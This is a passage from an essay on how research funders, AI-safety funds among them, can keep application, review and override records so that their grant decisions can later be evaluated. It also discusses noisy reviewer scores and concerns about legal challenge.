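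Safety funders that prefer a private arrangement could adapt an existing contract. EDMO's *Data Sharing Agreement* (2022), a template for online platforms that share data with researchers, has separate clauses on legal compliance, safeguards and access, and lists the researchers in an annex.

### A spreadsheet or a purpose-built system

A small philanthropic fund can keep almost all of these records in a spreadsheet. It needs one sheet with a row for each application, a second with a row for each review, and a log of decisions that staff add to but never edit. A separate, encrypted file links names to codes. The day before the fund makes its decisions, someone saves a locked copy of the spreadsheet and sends it to a person outside the fund. Following up 100 applicants at half an hour each takes about 50 hours of work, which costs little compared with the grants.

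Records are most at risk when the staff leave. Now that the Long-Term Future Fund is closing, an evaluator can use its old scores only if somebody keeps them, along with a record of when its thresholds changed. A fund should name a custodian for its records in its initial plan.

A government programme needs a more extensive record system, because it handles thousands of applications and many staff can change a file. Its software should automatically record every change to a score or budget, with the time and the person's name. It also needs rules on how long to keep records and which ones the public can request. But it can also link its records to other official data. Ginther and Heggeness used a national census of people completing doctorates to fill gaps in the NIH files. Outside researchers can request access to the NIH's restricted data.

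Adding such a system later is expensive, so a funder should build it before the first call. In August 2026, the NSF announced that many of its new funding calls would allow structured experiments on proposal design, award length, review methods and speed. To compare versions of the process, the agency will have to record which one each applicant went through.

### False precision and fear of challenge

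Some grantmakers object that a score of 3.6 implies a precision that nobody has, and the evidence largely supports them. Wang cites a study of 6,873 funded NIH grants that compared grants that later produced a highly cited paper with grants that didn't. The grant with the highly cited paper had the better review ranking 52% of the time, barely better than chance. That figure probably understates reviewers' ability, since all the grants had scored well enough to be funded. But in another study Wang cites, a competition's top-ranked proposal would have missed the cutoff between 9% and 35% of the time, depending on which pair of reviewers assessed it.

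An evaluator can work with inaccurate scores if the fund recorded them and how it used them. Noise even helps a cutoff study, because if 3.5 and 3.6 mean the same thing, applicants on either side of the cutoff are more alike. Noise is also a good reason to draw lots near the cutoff and to use several reviewers. In a study of 280 applications, also in Wang's review, the average score predicted the funding board's decision much better than a single reviewer's score did, but using more than four reviewers helped little. A fund that refuses to score applications is still uncertain about them and has no way to measure that uncertainty.

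The other objection is that unhappy applicants, journalists and lawyers could use the records against the fund. An applicant who learns that the director funded a lower-scoring proposal instead may complain, and in Europe people can usually request the personal data an organisation holds on them. But that right also covers emails and meeting notes, which are often more embarrassing than a log. A fund that can show it followed a dated rule is in a stronger position than one relying on staff's memories. The same records would let a fund tell rejected applicants how close they came, which Vincent Traag, who led RoRI's study, recommends.

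The main drawback of recording reasons for overrides is that staff may be less candid if they expect strangers to read them. They may write "portfolio fit" when they mean that they don't trust the applicant. A funder can reduce this problem by giving staff a short list of standard reasons, such as topic balance, risk of misuse, conflict of interest and concern about conduct, and keeping sensitive details in a separate restricted file. An evaluator mostly needs to know that an override happened, who made it, and whether it came before or after the scores and the draw. Staff can record these facts honestly without writing anything damaging about the applicant.
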